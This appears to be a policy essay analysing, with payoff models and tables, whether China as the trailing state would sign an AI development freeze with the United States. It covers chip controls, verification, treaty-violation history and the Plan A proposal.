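In the game, two states each choose whether to race. Each gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. Each state therefore does best by doing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state would do better by racing no matter what its rival did.

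With these payoffs, a state does better by holding back even if it has very little trust in its rival. If it thinks the rival will hold back with probability *q*, then holding back is worth 10q and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q). Holding back is better if *q* is above one ninth, or about 11 percent. This fits Katzke and Futerman's conclusion that inspections far from perfect could still support an agreement.

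The calculation gives both states the same payoffs, so it does not account for their unequal starting points. If a freeze were worth only 3 to the follower instead of 10, the follower would need to be at least 50 percent confident in the leader. If it were worth less than 2, the follower would do better by racing alone, however much it trusted the leader. The optimistic result therefore depends on the follower placing a high value on a freeze that leaves it second, which is the point in dispute. A model from the research organisation RAND, which weighs the perceived benefits of moving first against the perceived risks, gives a less optimistic result, suggesting that states will continue to have incentives to accelerate.

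Katzke and Futerman do discuss inequality in the context of war, where a state that cannot keep up might attack the leader's data centres or chip factories before the leader finishes its system. In one war game they cite, the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict. An article in Lawfare similarly describes a preventive attack as possibly "the laggard's last hope" of avoiding permanent military inferiority. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless, but think one might take the risk if the other were clearly about to gain a decisive advantage. Even a very unequal freeze looks attractive compared with a war between nuclear powers.

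The follower might also steal the leader's work, as the Soviet Union stole some of the Manhattan Project's secrets. Theft is much cheaper than war, and a follower that can steal enough to keep pace needs a freeze less. Better security at American companies could therefore make China more interested in one.

### Accidents in the leader's laboratories

A trailing state can also be harmed by the leader's mistakes. Losing control of superintelligence would damage the developer and its rival alike, whereas an ordinary weapon mainly harms the enemy, and the country that builds it has to fear only the enemy's response. *The Selfish Moratorium*, from Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, calls this shared damage a "public cost". China would suffer it if an American company lost control of its systems, but China has no authority to inspect the company's work or order it to stop.

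The essay summarises a model from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) that can be used to estimate how much this matters. In the model, a leader and a follower each choose to race or to pause. A state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. A state that pauses avoids that risk but is less likely to win. Each state receives 1 for winning safely and 1 − W for losing safely, where W is the winner's advantage, and loses C in a catastrophe.

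In this model, the leader's head start determines its chance of winning when both states make the same choice. A head start or a burst of speed makes more difference when uncertainty about the technology, σ, is low.

In one of the paper's settings, the winner takes everything (W = 1) and uncertainty is low (σ = 0.1). If both states race and the leader has an 80 percent chance of winning, the risk of catastrophe is 15 percent, with 12 points from the leader's laboratories and 3 from the follower's. If the follower alone stops, the risk falls only to 14.2 percent, because the leader is then almost certain to win. If the leader alone stops, it falls to 7.9 percent.

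Perhaps the best reason for a follower to want a freeze more than the leader does is that the follower can do very little to reduce the risk of a catastrophe without an agreement. A leader with the same fear of a catastrophe can cut the risk almost in half by stopping on its own.

### Letting the leader stop alone

The main objection, which also follows from this model, is that a follower might want the leader to stop but still prefer to keep going itself. The table shows the value of each outcome under the same settings, assuming a catastrophe is as bad as a win is good (C = 1).

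| What the two states do | Value to the leader | Value to the follower |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Both race | 0.53 | 0.02 |
| Only the follower races | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Only the leader races | 0.66 | −0.09 |

The follower does better by racing, whatever the leader does. The leader would rather pause if it could be sure that the follower would too. The follower is therefore the obstacle to a mutual pause here, the opposite of what Alexander's argument suggests.

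The reason is that the follower has more to gain from a burst of speed. If it races while the leader pauses, its chance of winning rises from 20 percent to 53 percent. The leader's chance would rise only from 80 to 95 percent if it raced while the follower paused. Roussel and colleagues work out how bad a catastrophe would have to be for a state to pause when its rival is pausing:

C ≥ [W ÷ (1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−(1 − s)/σ)) × (rival's chance of winning) − 1

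Here *s*, the probability that a state that races and wins avoids a catastrophe, is 0.85. For the leader in the example, C must be at least 0.04, so almost any catastrophe is bad enough. For the follower, C must be at least 3.1, so a catastrophe must be about three times as bad as winning is good.

The follower's temptation to race while the leader pauses grows with the leader's advantage. If the leader has a 90 percent chance of winning and C is between about 1.0 and 3.7, the leader will pause even if the follower races, so the follower races. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion". If C is above 3.7, both states pause. Subversion cannot happen between equals in their model, because both states then have the same reasons to race or pause.

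The model by Roussel and colleagues and the one by Aarne and Petrie give different results largely because they are based on different agreements. Aarne and Petrie's treaty makes the two blocs equals, so the follower gains a great deal. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a mutual pause makes development safer but leaves the leader with its 80 percent chance of winning. Both states still gain compared with a race, but the leader gains 0.27 and the follower only 0.18. A freeze that kept the United States ahead would be more like this pause than Aarne and Petrie's treaty.

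Roussel and colleagues think a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly see losing control of AI as a serious danger. They cite the 2023 open letter, which attracted more than 30,000 signatures, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit later that year, and opinion polls, mostly of Americans. This is little evidence about the follower, the state that takes more persuading. Both states also have the same C in the model, though Roussel and colleagues suggest that later work could let the states' beliefs differ. The KU Leuven essay accepts that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still think the benefits of racing outweigh the danger.

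Although the follower is tempted to race, it should sign a treaty with reliable inspections. Such a treaty would rule out the two outcomes in which only one state races, leaving the follower to choose between 0.20 for a mutual pause and 0.02 for a mutual race. Inspections may not be reliable enough to prevent secret cheating, which is the problem Gan's model addresses.

A follower could also refuse to sign in the hope that the leader would slow down anyway. In the example, this makes sense only if the follower thinks the leader is more than 51 percent likely to stop alone. China has little reason to be that confident about the American government, since Bessent ruled out a pause because he expected China to continue. It might have more hope of American companies, since Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to agree on limits among themselves and has not made this conditional on China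 doing the same. But these limits would only slow the leader down, so China would gain less from them than the 0.37 in the table and would still face some of the danger.

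## The view that the state behind would sign and then catch up

Many American opponents of a pause have the opposite worry from the Chinese critics. They expect American companies to stop and Chinese companies to keep going until they catch up. On this view, China would gladly accept a freeze, because it could more easily catch up with a leader that had stopped, and would end up with more control than the share *s* it had agreed to.

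### The objection in Washington

The politicians who raise this worry have mostly been arguing against a different policy. On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei's essay, House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN, "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us." Murphy (2026), in *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, reports that Johnson was rejecting an emergency moratorium by Congress, which would have bound only American companies. Dominican Republic Post's *US speaker rejects AI pause, warns of losing edge to China* (2026) reports that Johnson repeated the point two days later and added that companies could slow down if they wanted to. That is hard to reconcile with his objection, since a voluntary slowdown would give China the same opening. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump has also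 warned that regulation could let China eclipse the United States.

Bessent said on 8 September that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). His remark the same day that the Chinese "won't pause" could mean that Beijing would refuse to sign a freeze, or that it would sign one and keep advancing its AI. A week later he offered to discuss shared risks with China (Curi and Caputo, *Scoop*, 2026), but the administration still rejected a slowdown.

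The full argument comes from the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank in Virginia. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) claim that China strongly prefers international limits on AI because it is behind in the most capable models and the hardware to run them, and would gain by slowing everyone else down while it speeds up. They also claim that China intends to cheat, knowing that American law would hold American companies to a treaty while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies ignored it. Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to develop AI as fast as possible and to deny China chips, software, cloud computing and talent.

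Dodge and Hochberg offer little evidence that China wants such limits. They cite the action plan and the international AI organisation that China proposed in July 2025, but they describe these as being about cooperation, sharing technology and common governance. Neither would cap capabilities. Chinese officials did not take up the slowdown proposals of September 2026 either, although the attached chip restrictions gave them another reason to object. Dodge and Hochberg also say that China will join an agreement only if it expects a comparative advantage from it. By that reasoning, China would show bad faith if it signed and would be racing if it refused. Qi's experts similarly treated every American position as containment.

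Amodei accepts part of the argument. According to Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), he thinks democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead, because Chinese projects could pull ahead if they slowed further. With a six-month lead, American companies could take up to eighteen months over work that would otherwise take twelve. Amodei described a similar dilemma to ChinaTalk in February 2025, saying that a country with a lead can use part of it for safety, while evenly matched rivals are in a much worse position. This limit applies only to a slowdown that China does not join.

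A bigger lead would buy more time, which is one reason Amodei wants tighter chip controls. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, suggests that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. But tighter controls would strengthen China's case for refusing a freeze.

### How the follower could keep moving

A ban on building stronger models would not by itself stop capabilities from spreading from the leader to the follower. Anthropic says Chinese models are close behind because of talented researchers, loopholes in export controls and large-scale distillation of American models. American companies would still sell access to their best models during a freeze, so Chinese developers could keep distilling them. Theft could close the gap faster. *the scramble getting in position to pace the frontier*, an essay from September 2026, lists stolen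 models and a Chinese breakthrough in training methods among the things Washington would have to consider before slowing down for even a month. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends better protection against theft and limits on distillation, and wants the government to prepare verification measures with China. Those policies seem compatible, and the first two would make a freeze safer for the leader.

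An agreement could also spread knowledge deliberately. Dodge and Hochberg cite Atoms for Peace, which President Eisenhower proposed in 1953 to share nuclear materials and expertise for peaceful purposes. Some of the technology and trained staff ended up in weapons programmes. Plan A would help the follower in a similar way, but its designers intend it to have that effect.

Chip factories would also keep running during a freeze. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the West's hold over chip-making tools and other scarce inputs has a half-life of five to ten years. Taken literally, a two-year freeze would use up 13 to 24 percent of the advantage, and a ten-year freeze 50 to 75 percent. Someone who thinks the United States is at its strongest now will not want it to spend those years under a freeze. For the moment, though, the advantage may be growing. Anthropic cites an analysis in which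 Huawei produces 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

A closed political system is also harder to observe. An American company that broke a freeze would have to worry about courts, Congress, journalists and its own employees. A Chinese company would have much less to fear from courts, legislators, journalists or employees if its government wanted it to continue.

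Dodge and Hochberg go further and call meaningful verification "almost impossible", because the same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign with no change an inspector could see. That is a good objection to a treaty about how countries use AI, but a freeze would restrict building stronger models, which currently takes large data centres. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, concludes that states could probably verify many AI agreements without speculative technology, though some would need major investment in monitoring.

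Dodge and Hochberg's policy also requires tracking chips. They want export controls to cover cloud access and even chips already sold, though they admit that current enforcement has serious gaps. If Washington could track chips well enough to keep them from China, it could presumably use some of the same methods to check compliance with a treaty.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

One historical case, the Soviet biological weapons programme, supports this view very strongly. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969. Three years later the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling them, and then expanded its programme. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility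 in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but had little firm evidence of the programme's scale until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

The Soviet biological weapons program is a close parallel to the AI case. Soviet biologists had fallen behind the West in genetics and molecular biology, and some of them promoted the weapons work partly as a way to catch up. After the United States ended its own program, the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and continued its weapons work for nearly two decades.

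But the convention had no inspections. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The case is therefore strong evidence that a government may break a treaty nobody checks, but weaker evidence about a treaty with inspectors. By contrast, American satellites in 1983 found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that violated the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. A big data centre is more like the radar than a laboratory, although research into better training methods might be as hard to detect as the biologists' work.

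Dodge and Hochberg also cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles. The other powers knew about the violations and did nothing, so better monitoring would not have helped. A leading state that caught a trailing state cheating on an AI freeze would have an easier response, since it could resume its own development without going to war.

### China's record

Dodge and Hochberg criticize China mainly over trade. They say that it takes the benefits of trade agreements and uses state power to avoid the obligations, gaining access to markets where courts enforce the rules while protecting its own. American governments of both parties have made similar complaints since China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, especially about subsidies and pressure on foreign companies to hand over technology. In 2020 China promised the first Trump administration that it would buy an extra $200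 billion of American goods and services over two years, but it fell far short.

China's defenders reply that the pandemic disrupted trade almost as soon as the two governments signed that deal. They also point out that China has usually changed the law or tariff in question after losing a WTO case. Critics answer that the changes often came late or were narrow, and that informal pressure on companies is hard to prove in a trade dispute. The American record also has flaws. The United States has blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, and a WTO panel ruled in 2020 that American tariffs on Chinese goods broke the rules.

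Both accounts could be largely right. China may comply better with specific, verifiable commitments than with broad ones about how its economy works. If so, a freeze with a few measurable limits would be more likely to succeed than a general promise of restraint.

In 2015, Xi and President Barack Obama agreed that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for its own firms. That agreement may be a closer precedent than any trade deal. Security companies reported fewer Chinese intrusions, although the decline had begun before the agreement. By 2018, American officials were accusing China of violating it. Relations had worsened a great deal by then, so it is hard to know whether China never meant to keep the promise or stopped seeing a reason to.

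Dodge and Hochberg add examples of chip smuggling to the American accusations of distillation, which China denies. Even if all the accusations are true, they are better evidence that Chinese companies are determined to catch up than that Beijing would break a treaty, because China never agreed to American export controls or American AI companies' terms of use.

### The leader could cheat too

China has the same fear about the United States, and the difference in compute gives it more reason to worry. Anthropic cites one study's estimate that, with tighter controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. At that ratio, if the United States diverted 5 percent of its compute to a secret project, China would have to divert 55 percent of its own to match it.

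The American project would also start with the better model, so it would extend the lead from the first day while a Chinese project was still catching up.

Beijing has little reason to count on American institutions to rule out cheating, as Dodge and Hochberg say they did with Cold War treaties. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons agency Biopreparat, later said that he and his colleagues had believed the United States was secretly continuing its own biological weapons programme. They were wrong, but the belief made the Soviet violation easier to justify. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only when each side is confident enough that the other is constrained, and wants a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes that does not depend on trust. A trailing state with less compute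 should want those brakes at least as much as the leader does.

A follower also can't overtake the leader by copying it, so copying alone would not let China pull away, as Bessent feared. In the earlier example, only a fifth of the follower's progress comes from its own research, so it would slow down sharply after drawing level. Bauschard also asks how a marginal advantage in models would become military domination, when drones need factories, minerals and trained engineers as well as software. But a follower with frontier models could use them to speed up its own research, and a short breakout might then matter a great deal.

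### Locked in or catching up

The predictions that a freeze would keep China's models permanently behind and that it would let them catch up rest on different assumptions about how much of China's progress would continue after signing. If none did, the 12-point gap in the example would stay at 12, as the Chinese critics fear. If all of it did, China would catch up in about a year. At a quarter of its usual progress it would need about four years, and at a tenth about ten. After a two-year freeze at a tenth of its usual progress, China would still be about ten points behind.

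How far the trailing state could catch up under a freeze would depend on the terms. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would restrict dangerous AI research as well as large-scale training. Such an agreement would probably leave the trailing state less to copy and less room to make its own discoveries. A common ceiling on capabilities would instead let it catch up without cheating.

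Both sides could also be partly right if China's models reached the frozen American level while the gap in compute kept widening.

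## The view that acceptance depends on the terms

People who think acceptance depends on the terms expect China to sign some agreements and reject others, so they argue less about Chinese intentions and more about what an agreement should contain. The views so far mostly treat a freeze as a single offer that China would take or refuse, but Washington could attach chips, tariff cuts or threats to the offer, and negotiators could replace the freeze with a different kind of limit.

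Not everyone who holds this view expects negotiators to find terms that both sides would accept. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* collects responses to the AI Futures Project's scenario. One commentator thinks China might accept equality with the United States in AI but would reject any deal that enshrined American superiority. Another adds that America will insist on staying ahead. Mowshowitz says that if they are right, there is probably no agreement that both governments would sign, although many deals have looked impossible for the same reason until governments suddenly made them.

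### The bargaining range

Two states can agree only on deals that both prefer to racing, and these deals make up the bargaining range. To see how the terms affect this range, take the earlier comparison with Y = 1, Z = 4, equal costs, and a catastrophe risk of 10 percent under an agreement and 20 percent in a race. Suppose both governments expect a race to give the leader 0.6 of all control and the follower 0.4.

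Racing is then worth 0.8 × (1 + 4 × 0.4) = 2.08 to the follower. A plain freeze that leaves it with a share of 0.3 is worth 0.9 × (1 + 4 × 0.3) = 1.98, so the follower refuses.

| Outcome | Value to the follower | Value to the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 2.08 | 2.72 |
| Plain freeze, follower's share 0.3 | 1.98 | 3.42 |
| Plain freeze, and the leader pays 0.3 | 2.28 | 3.12 |
| Common ceiling, follower's share 0.4 | 2.34 | 3.06 |

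Compared with racing, the leader gains 0.70 from the plain freeze and the follower loses 0.10, so a payment from the leader to the follower of between 0.10 and 0.70 would leave both better off. A common ceiling that let the follower rise to a share of 0.4 would also leave both better off than racing, though the leader would gain less than from the plain freeze.

Without side payments, the follower needs a share of at least 0.33 here, and the leader will let it have up to 0.49. The width of that range depends on how much danger the agreement removes. If a race carried a 40 percent risk, the range would run from 0.18 to 0.68, and the plain freeze would succeed without payment. A larger capability gap shifts the range without changing its width. If both governments expected the follower to get only 0.1 from racing, the follower would accept as little as 0.06, but the leader would offer no more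 than 0.23.

If both states are too optimistic about the race, there may be no payment they would both accept. Suppose China expects half of all control from a race and the United States expects 0.7. They cannot both be right, but each will bargain on its own forecast. To sign the plain freeze, China would want a payment of at least 0.42, and the United States would pay at most 0.38. Better evidence about who is winning might then help them reach an agreement more than another concession would.

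### What the leader could offer

Chips are the obvious thing for Washington to offer, because the American lead in compute is one of China's better reasons to refuse a freeze. *Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group in December 2026, compares two American policies. Under a transactional policy, Chinese companies would rent American chips through large American cloud providers. Under strict enforcement, Washington would stop smuggling and remote access and withdraw licences for Nvidia's H200 chip. The difference between the two scenarios gives a rough idea of what Washington could offer in exchange for a freeze, although Rhodium was not trying to estimate that.

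| Chinese chip production to 2030 | American advantage in compute, transactional policy | American advantage in compute, strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Grows slowly | 5 to 1 | 17 to 1 |
| Grows quickly | 3 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

If Chinese production grows slowly, China would have about 17 percent of the two countries' combined compute under the transactional policy and 6 percent under strict enforcement. If production grows quickly, the figures are 25 and 17 percent. American chips are therefore worth most to China if its own production grows slowly. Rhodium Group also says that Beijing is trying to do without American chips to become self-reliant, so it may value them less than the table suggests.

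It also matters whether China buys the chips or rents access to them. Chips that China owns would stay in China if the agreement collapsed, but Washington could cut off rented computing immediately, which makes renting safer for the United States and less valuable to China. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* suggests a middle option in which Washington would tie the quality of exported chips to what Chinese factories can make and keep a fixed American advantage in compute. China would stop falling further behind but would not catch up.

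According to a summary in Financial Radars' *Op-Ed*, the writer Sebastian Mallaby would go much further and scrap the chip controls in exchange for a joint strategy, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, to keep advanced AI away from rogue actors. But Washington could not then offer to lift the controls in exchange for a freeze.

The most direct incentive would be access to the leader's best model. If an American company licensed its frontier model to Chinese companies at signing, the 12-point gap in the earlier example would close immediately, instead of in about a year through copying. But China would also have a better starting point for a breakout, and American companies would presumably want compensation for sharing their most valuable product.

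Trade concessions would not change the balance in AI, and the United States and China already negotiate over trade and AI at the same meetings. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the September summit produced both the AI channel and a promise to keep working on tariff cuts for $30 billion worth of goods. The White House also said that China had agreed to import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in 2027 and 2028. Nothing suggests that either government agreed to the AI channel in return for tariff cuts or coal purchases. Agreeing to stop building better AI would be a far larger concession than setting up a channel, and a government that cares mainly about its future power may not make it in return for lower tariffs on its exports.

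### What the leader could threaten

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein have moved towards favouring American pressure on China. After the Chinese company DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1 with its own reasoning model, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argued in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that the rational American response was to collaborate. In their October 2026 article for Lawfare, they still want a mutual deal. But they expect China to refuse permanent second place, and conclude that Washington must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to get a deal.

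Washington could restrict China's trade in general or only its access to advanced computing. In the example, a general trade embargo could reduce the value of racing to the follower by 0.3, from 2.08 to 1.78. The follower would then do better to accept the plain freeze, worth 1.98, even without a payment from the leader.

But China could retaliate. Suppose this would also lower the leader's value by 0.3. If China still refused, carrying out the threat would reduce the leader's value from 2.72 to 2.42 and gain it only a reputation for keeping its word. China might therefore think the leader was bluffing.

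The United States might hold back from punishing China for refusing to pause AI, as it has over cyberespionage. In NCAFP's *U.S.-China Next Generation Working Group* (2026), a collection from an American foreign policy committee, Amanda Hsiao of the consultancy Eurasia Group attributes the present truce to a year in which both governments discovered how much economic pain the other could inflict. Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) reports that the Trump administration chose not to answer Chinese cyberespionage with new export controls or sanctions because it feared upsetting that truce. The administration might take a greater risk over AI if it thought human survival was at stake.

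The threat could also weaken over time. Bown (2026), in *Negotiating a win-win end to the lose-lose US-China trade war*, proposes that the two countries negotiate ways to depend less on each other for technology and critical minerals. This would lower the risk of another trade war, but it would also give each government less to threaten the other with.

A threat to cut off computing is easier to believe because the leader could gain by carrying it out. If chip controls reduced the follower's expected share of a race from 0.4 to 0.3, racing would be worth only 1.76 to the follower, which would then prefer the plain freeze. The value of racing to the leader would rise from 2.72 to 3.04. But the threat works only if China believes that signing will end the controls, and Washington would have the same reason to keep them after China signed. If they stayed in force and reduced the follower's share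 under the freeze to 0.2, the freeze would be worth only 1.62 to the follower, which would refuse again.

Tighter controls might also speed up the growth of China's own chip industry, as Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang and others argue. Carrying out the threat would then do less damage each year, so Washington might get more from using the threat early, while China would have a reason to delay.

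The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* expects Beijing to resist agreements that constrain its AI development, partly because Chinese leaders have never lived through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis. Chinese officials may also remember how the Cold War ended. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), an American columnist recalls telling someone in Beijing about the growth of nuclear cooperation between Washington and Moscow. The person replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

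### When the follower has to pay

The leader may be the government that needs persuading, as in Aarne and Petrie's game. Suppose both governments expect the leader to win 0.9 of all control in a race. Racing is then worth 3.68 to the leader, more than the 3.42 it would get from the plain freeze. The follower would gain 0.86 from the freeze, so it could give up the 0.26 that the leader needs and still be better off.

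China could offer guaranteed supplies of rare earths, accept more inspections than the United States does, or agree to a smaller quota of chips. A smaller quota would be dangerous for a country that already worries about the leader's compute. China might also find it humiliating to make concessions in exchange for second place, a factor the numbers don't include.

In this example, the plain freeze needs no payment if both governments expect the follower to win between 0.18 and 0.37 of all control by racing. Below that range the follower has to pay the leader, and above it the leader has to pay the follower. One of Plan A's creators, from the AI Futures Project, accepted much the same pattern in a discussion with a critic, writing that if China catches up, it will have less reason to want a deal but the United States will have more.

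This gives both governments a reason to wait. China may hope to get better terms by closing the gap, and the United States by widening it. Each month of waiting also brings them closer to the danger they want to avoid.

### What an agreement could limit

An apparently equal limit can favour one side heavily, depending on what it measures.

| What the agreement limits | Which side it tends to favour |
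|---|---|
| Each side's existing capability (a freeze) | The leader, unless the follower can keep copying |
| Capability, at a common ceiling | The follower, especially if the ceiling is at the leader's present level |
| The size of a training run | The side with better training methods |
| Total chips, with the same number for both | The follower, although better chips still help the leader |
| Total electricity for data centres, with the same number for both | The side whose chips do more work per watt |
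| Total compute, at the existing ratio | The leader |
| The rate of progress | The leader, because the gap in capability remains |
| Any of these for a fixed period | The side whose position improves more before the period ends |

The height of the ceiling matters a good deal. If the ceiling in the earlier example were 130, the leader, now at 100, would reach it in 15 months, and the follower about a year later. The leader would have the stronger model throughout those 27 months, and some of what it did with that advantage might be hard to reverse.

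Quotas on compute raise a similar problem. If the leader again has five units of compute and the follower one, a cap of five units each would let the follower grow fivefold and the leader not at all. A quota that kept the ratio at five to one, as the naval treaties of the 1920s fixed ratios for battleships, would make the leader's advantage part of the agreement. Washington would find the equal cap hard to accept, and Beijing the fixed ratio. They might settle on a ratio that moved gradually in China's favour.

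In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft agreement whose main measure is a limit on training. It would ban runs of more than 10²⁴ computing operations, roughly a twentieth of what outside researchers think OpenAI used for GPT-4, released in 2023. Countries could keep using current AI applications considered safe, and inspectors would track chips and how they are used. A ban on dangerous research would stop companies from getting around the limit with better methods.

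The limit on training is the same for everyone, but its effect is close to a freeze. China could not train a new model large enough to match the best American models, while American companies would keep whatever models the agreement let them use. Yet Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks. These points are compatible because the United States might keep better models but lose the chance to turn them into a much greater advantage.

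Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until people can develop superintelligence safely, which they say could take decades. China could therefore remain second for decades. An agreement that expired after five years would be easier to reconcile with Salib and Goldstein's view that China would refuse *permanent* second place, but a known end date would encourage both sides to stockpile chips and data for when the limits ended. Scher and colleagues instead propose introducing the agreement in stages, which could let the trailing state see how the leading state behaves before accepting the strictest terms.

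### Plan A

Plan A tries to win China's agreement by letting it catch up. In the scenario, China has reason to sign in 2029 because the United States is well ahead in AI and compute, and its lead is compounding. The deal opens up research and gives China a growing share of the world's compute.

The research organisation Forethought reports the plan's figures for compute in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*.

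| Share of the world's compute | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deal | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| In 2040 | 35% | 20% | 45% |

The American advantage over China in compute would fall from ten to one to less than two to one. But because the world's total compute would grow about ten-thousandfold by 2040, the United States could give up a large part of its share without giving up any chips. It would still end up with more than 4,000 times as much compute as it had before the deal.

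Some of the plan's other requirements look modest. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, put the cost of the initial monitoring hardware at less than ten billion dollars. They add that each country would regulate its own companies and could check what the other countries were doing.

The AI Futures Project calls the plan a recommendation and does not expect governments to carry it out as written. Even if they did, it thinks the deal would have about a 50 percent chance of dissolving or seriously degrading before 2040. It sees about a 10 percent chance that a secret project would build AI better than top human experts without being detected. It is therefore more worried about governments abandoning the agreement than about undetected cheating.

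Governments might abandon a freeze because they could not agree on what it allowed. In the scenario, a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 from research into models that keep learning after release. Chinese regulators think the work is safe, and American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain and threaten each other until Xi agrees to a ban that covers both countries.

A critic in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for settling such arguments. A weaker state usually wants rules that limit what a stronger one can demand, but Plan A would leave the result to bargaining power. An author replied that the team had debated how much structure to add and would welcome a better design. The author thought even a deal that left governments to improvise case by case would improve on the present.

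Forethought has a more serious objection to the growth in compute. Plan A pauses most software progress but lets chips accumulate, and if the deal failed, companies could use them for recursive self-improvement. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute would make that process about five times faster. By 2033, after compute had grown about a hundredfold, the process would run about 25 times faster than without the pause, and by 2040, after another hundredfold increase, about 600 times faster. A transition that would have taken a year before the pause would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

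A state that broke the agreement would also have published but forbidden methods ready to use. If it could build superintelligence within a week, its rival would have very little time to respond, and either state might break the agreement first because it feared the other was about to.

Plan A would make each side's computing vulnerable to the other. American companies would put nearly all their data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and Chinese companies would put theirs in Canada. The chips would stop working unless the rival country kept sending them encrypted messages. If China caught the United States cheating, it could destroy the American data centres, and the United States could destroy China's in return.

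China might find this threat hard to carry out. Each country would also keep its old share of compute in "cold storage", out of the other's reach. If both sides destroyed the rest, the American advantage over China would return to ten to one. To punish American cheating, China would therefore have to give up most of its relative gains, and hesitating for a few days could be fatal. Forethought doubts that either government would carry out the threat, because it would have to destroy most of the economy, including chip factories and robots as well as data centres.

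By the same arithmetic, China also has to worry that the leader could recover its old advantage by starting a dispute that ended in mutual destruction, although the leader would suffer enormous economic damage too. The critic suggests that China might fear an unstable American president using the system for some unrelated reason, and thinks China might use it itself if its economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's did.

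Forethought leans towards stopping the growth of chips first and letting software improve slowly. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, a contributor from Lightcone, which helped produce the scenario, prefers a similar approach. The contributor thinks heavy restrictions on the supply of compute could by themselves gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

Either change would make a collapse less dangerous, but it could remove one of Plan A's main attractions for China. If the total stopped growing at today's shares, the United States would stay ten to one ahead unless it handed over existing chips. Forethought sees some benefit in that, because it worries that Plan A would leave China much better placed to win a race after a collapse. It wants a version that does more to preserve the present balance. China might still learn from improving software, but Forethought would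 tighten security to limit leaks to secret projects.

The other difficulty is keeping the agreement stable over time. Friedman points out that monitoring can show whether a state has broken an agreement but cannot give the state a reason to keep accepting it as power shifts. A review of Plan A on the blog Bayesian Investor discusses the hope that powerful AI could one day enforce such agreements, but expects that ability to be weak when the plan needs it.

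### Countries further behind than China

A plain freeze would be hardest on countries with no advanced AI of their own, because it would hold them at a much lower level than China. A common ceiling would at least let them build up to it, if they could afford to. They could also benefit if the leading countries had to share their models or the income from them.

Plan A would be more generous to these countries than most proposals. Their companies could use the public research, and by 2040 countries other than the United States and China would together hold 45 percent of all compute. Owning compute could give them some protection. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* argues that foreign governments will hesitate to cut off a continent's access to AI models if that continent owns a meaningful share of the world's compute.

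But most of these countries would have little say in the original terms. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the agreement would start with the United States and China and later include countries with major AI programmes or important parts of the chip supply chain. The Netherlands, which makes the most advanced chip-making machines, could bargain over joining, but Bangladesh has nothing comparable to withhold. Another participant in the discussion of Plan A expects the most powerful states and companies to agree to shut everyone else out.

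Washington and Beijing might also resist sharing control with others. The critic of Plan A thinks China would object to a system in which democracies could outvote it. Forethought also raises a military problem. If Europe caught up with the frontier, some of its data centres would have to be within reach of the United States and some within reach of China. Washington would then have to trust Beijing to destroy part of Europe's compute if Europe broke the agreement, but China could instead join Europe in breaking it.

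## How far behind in AI models, and how it is measured

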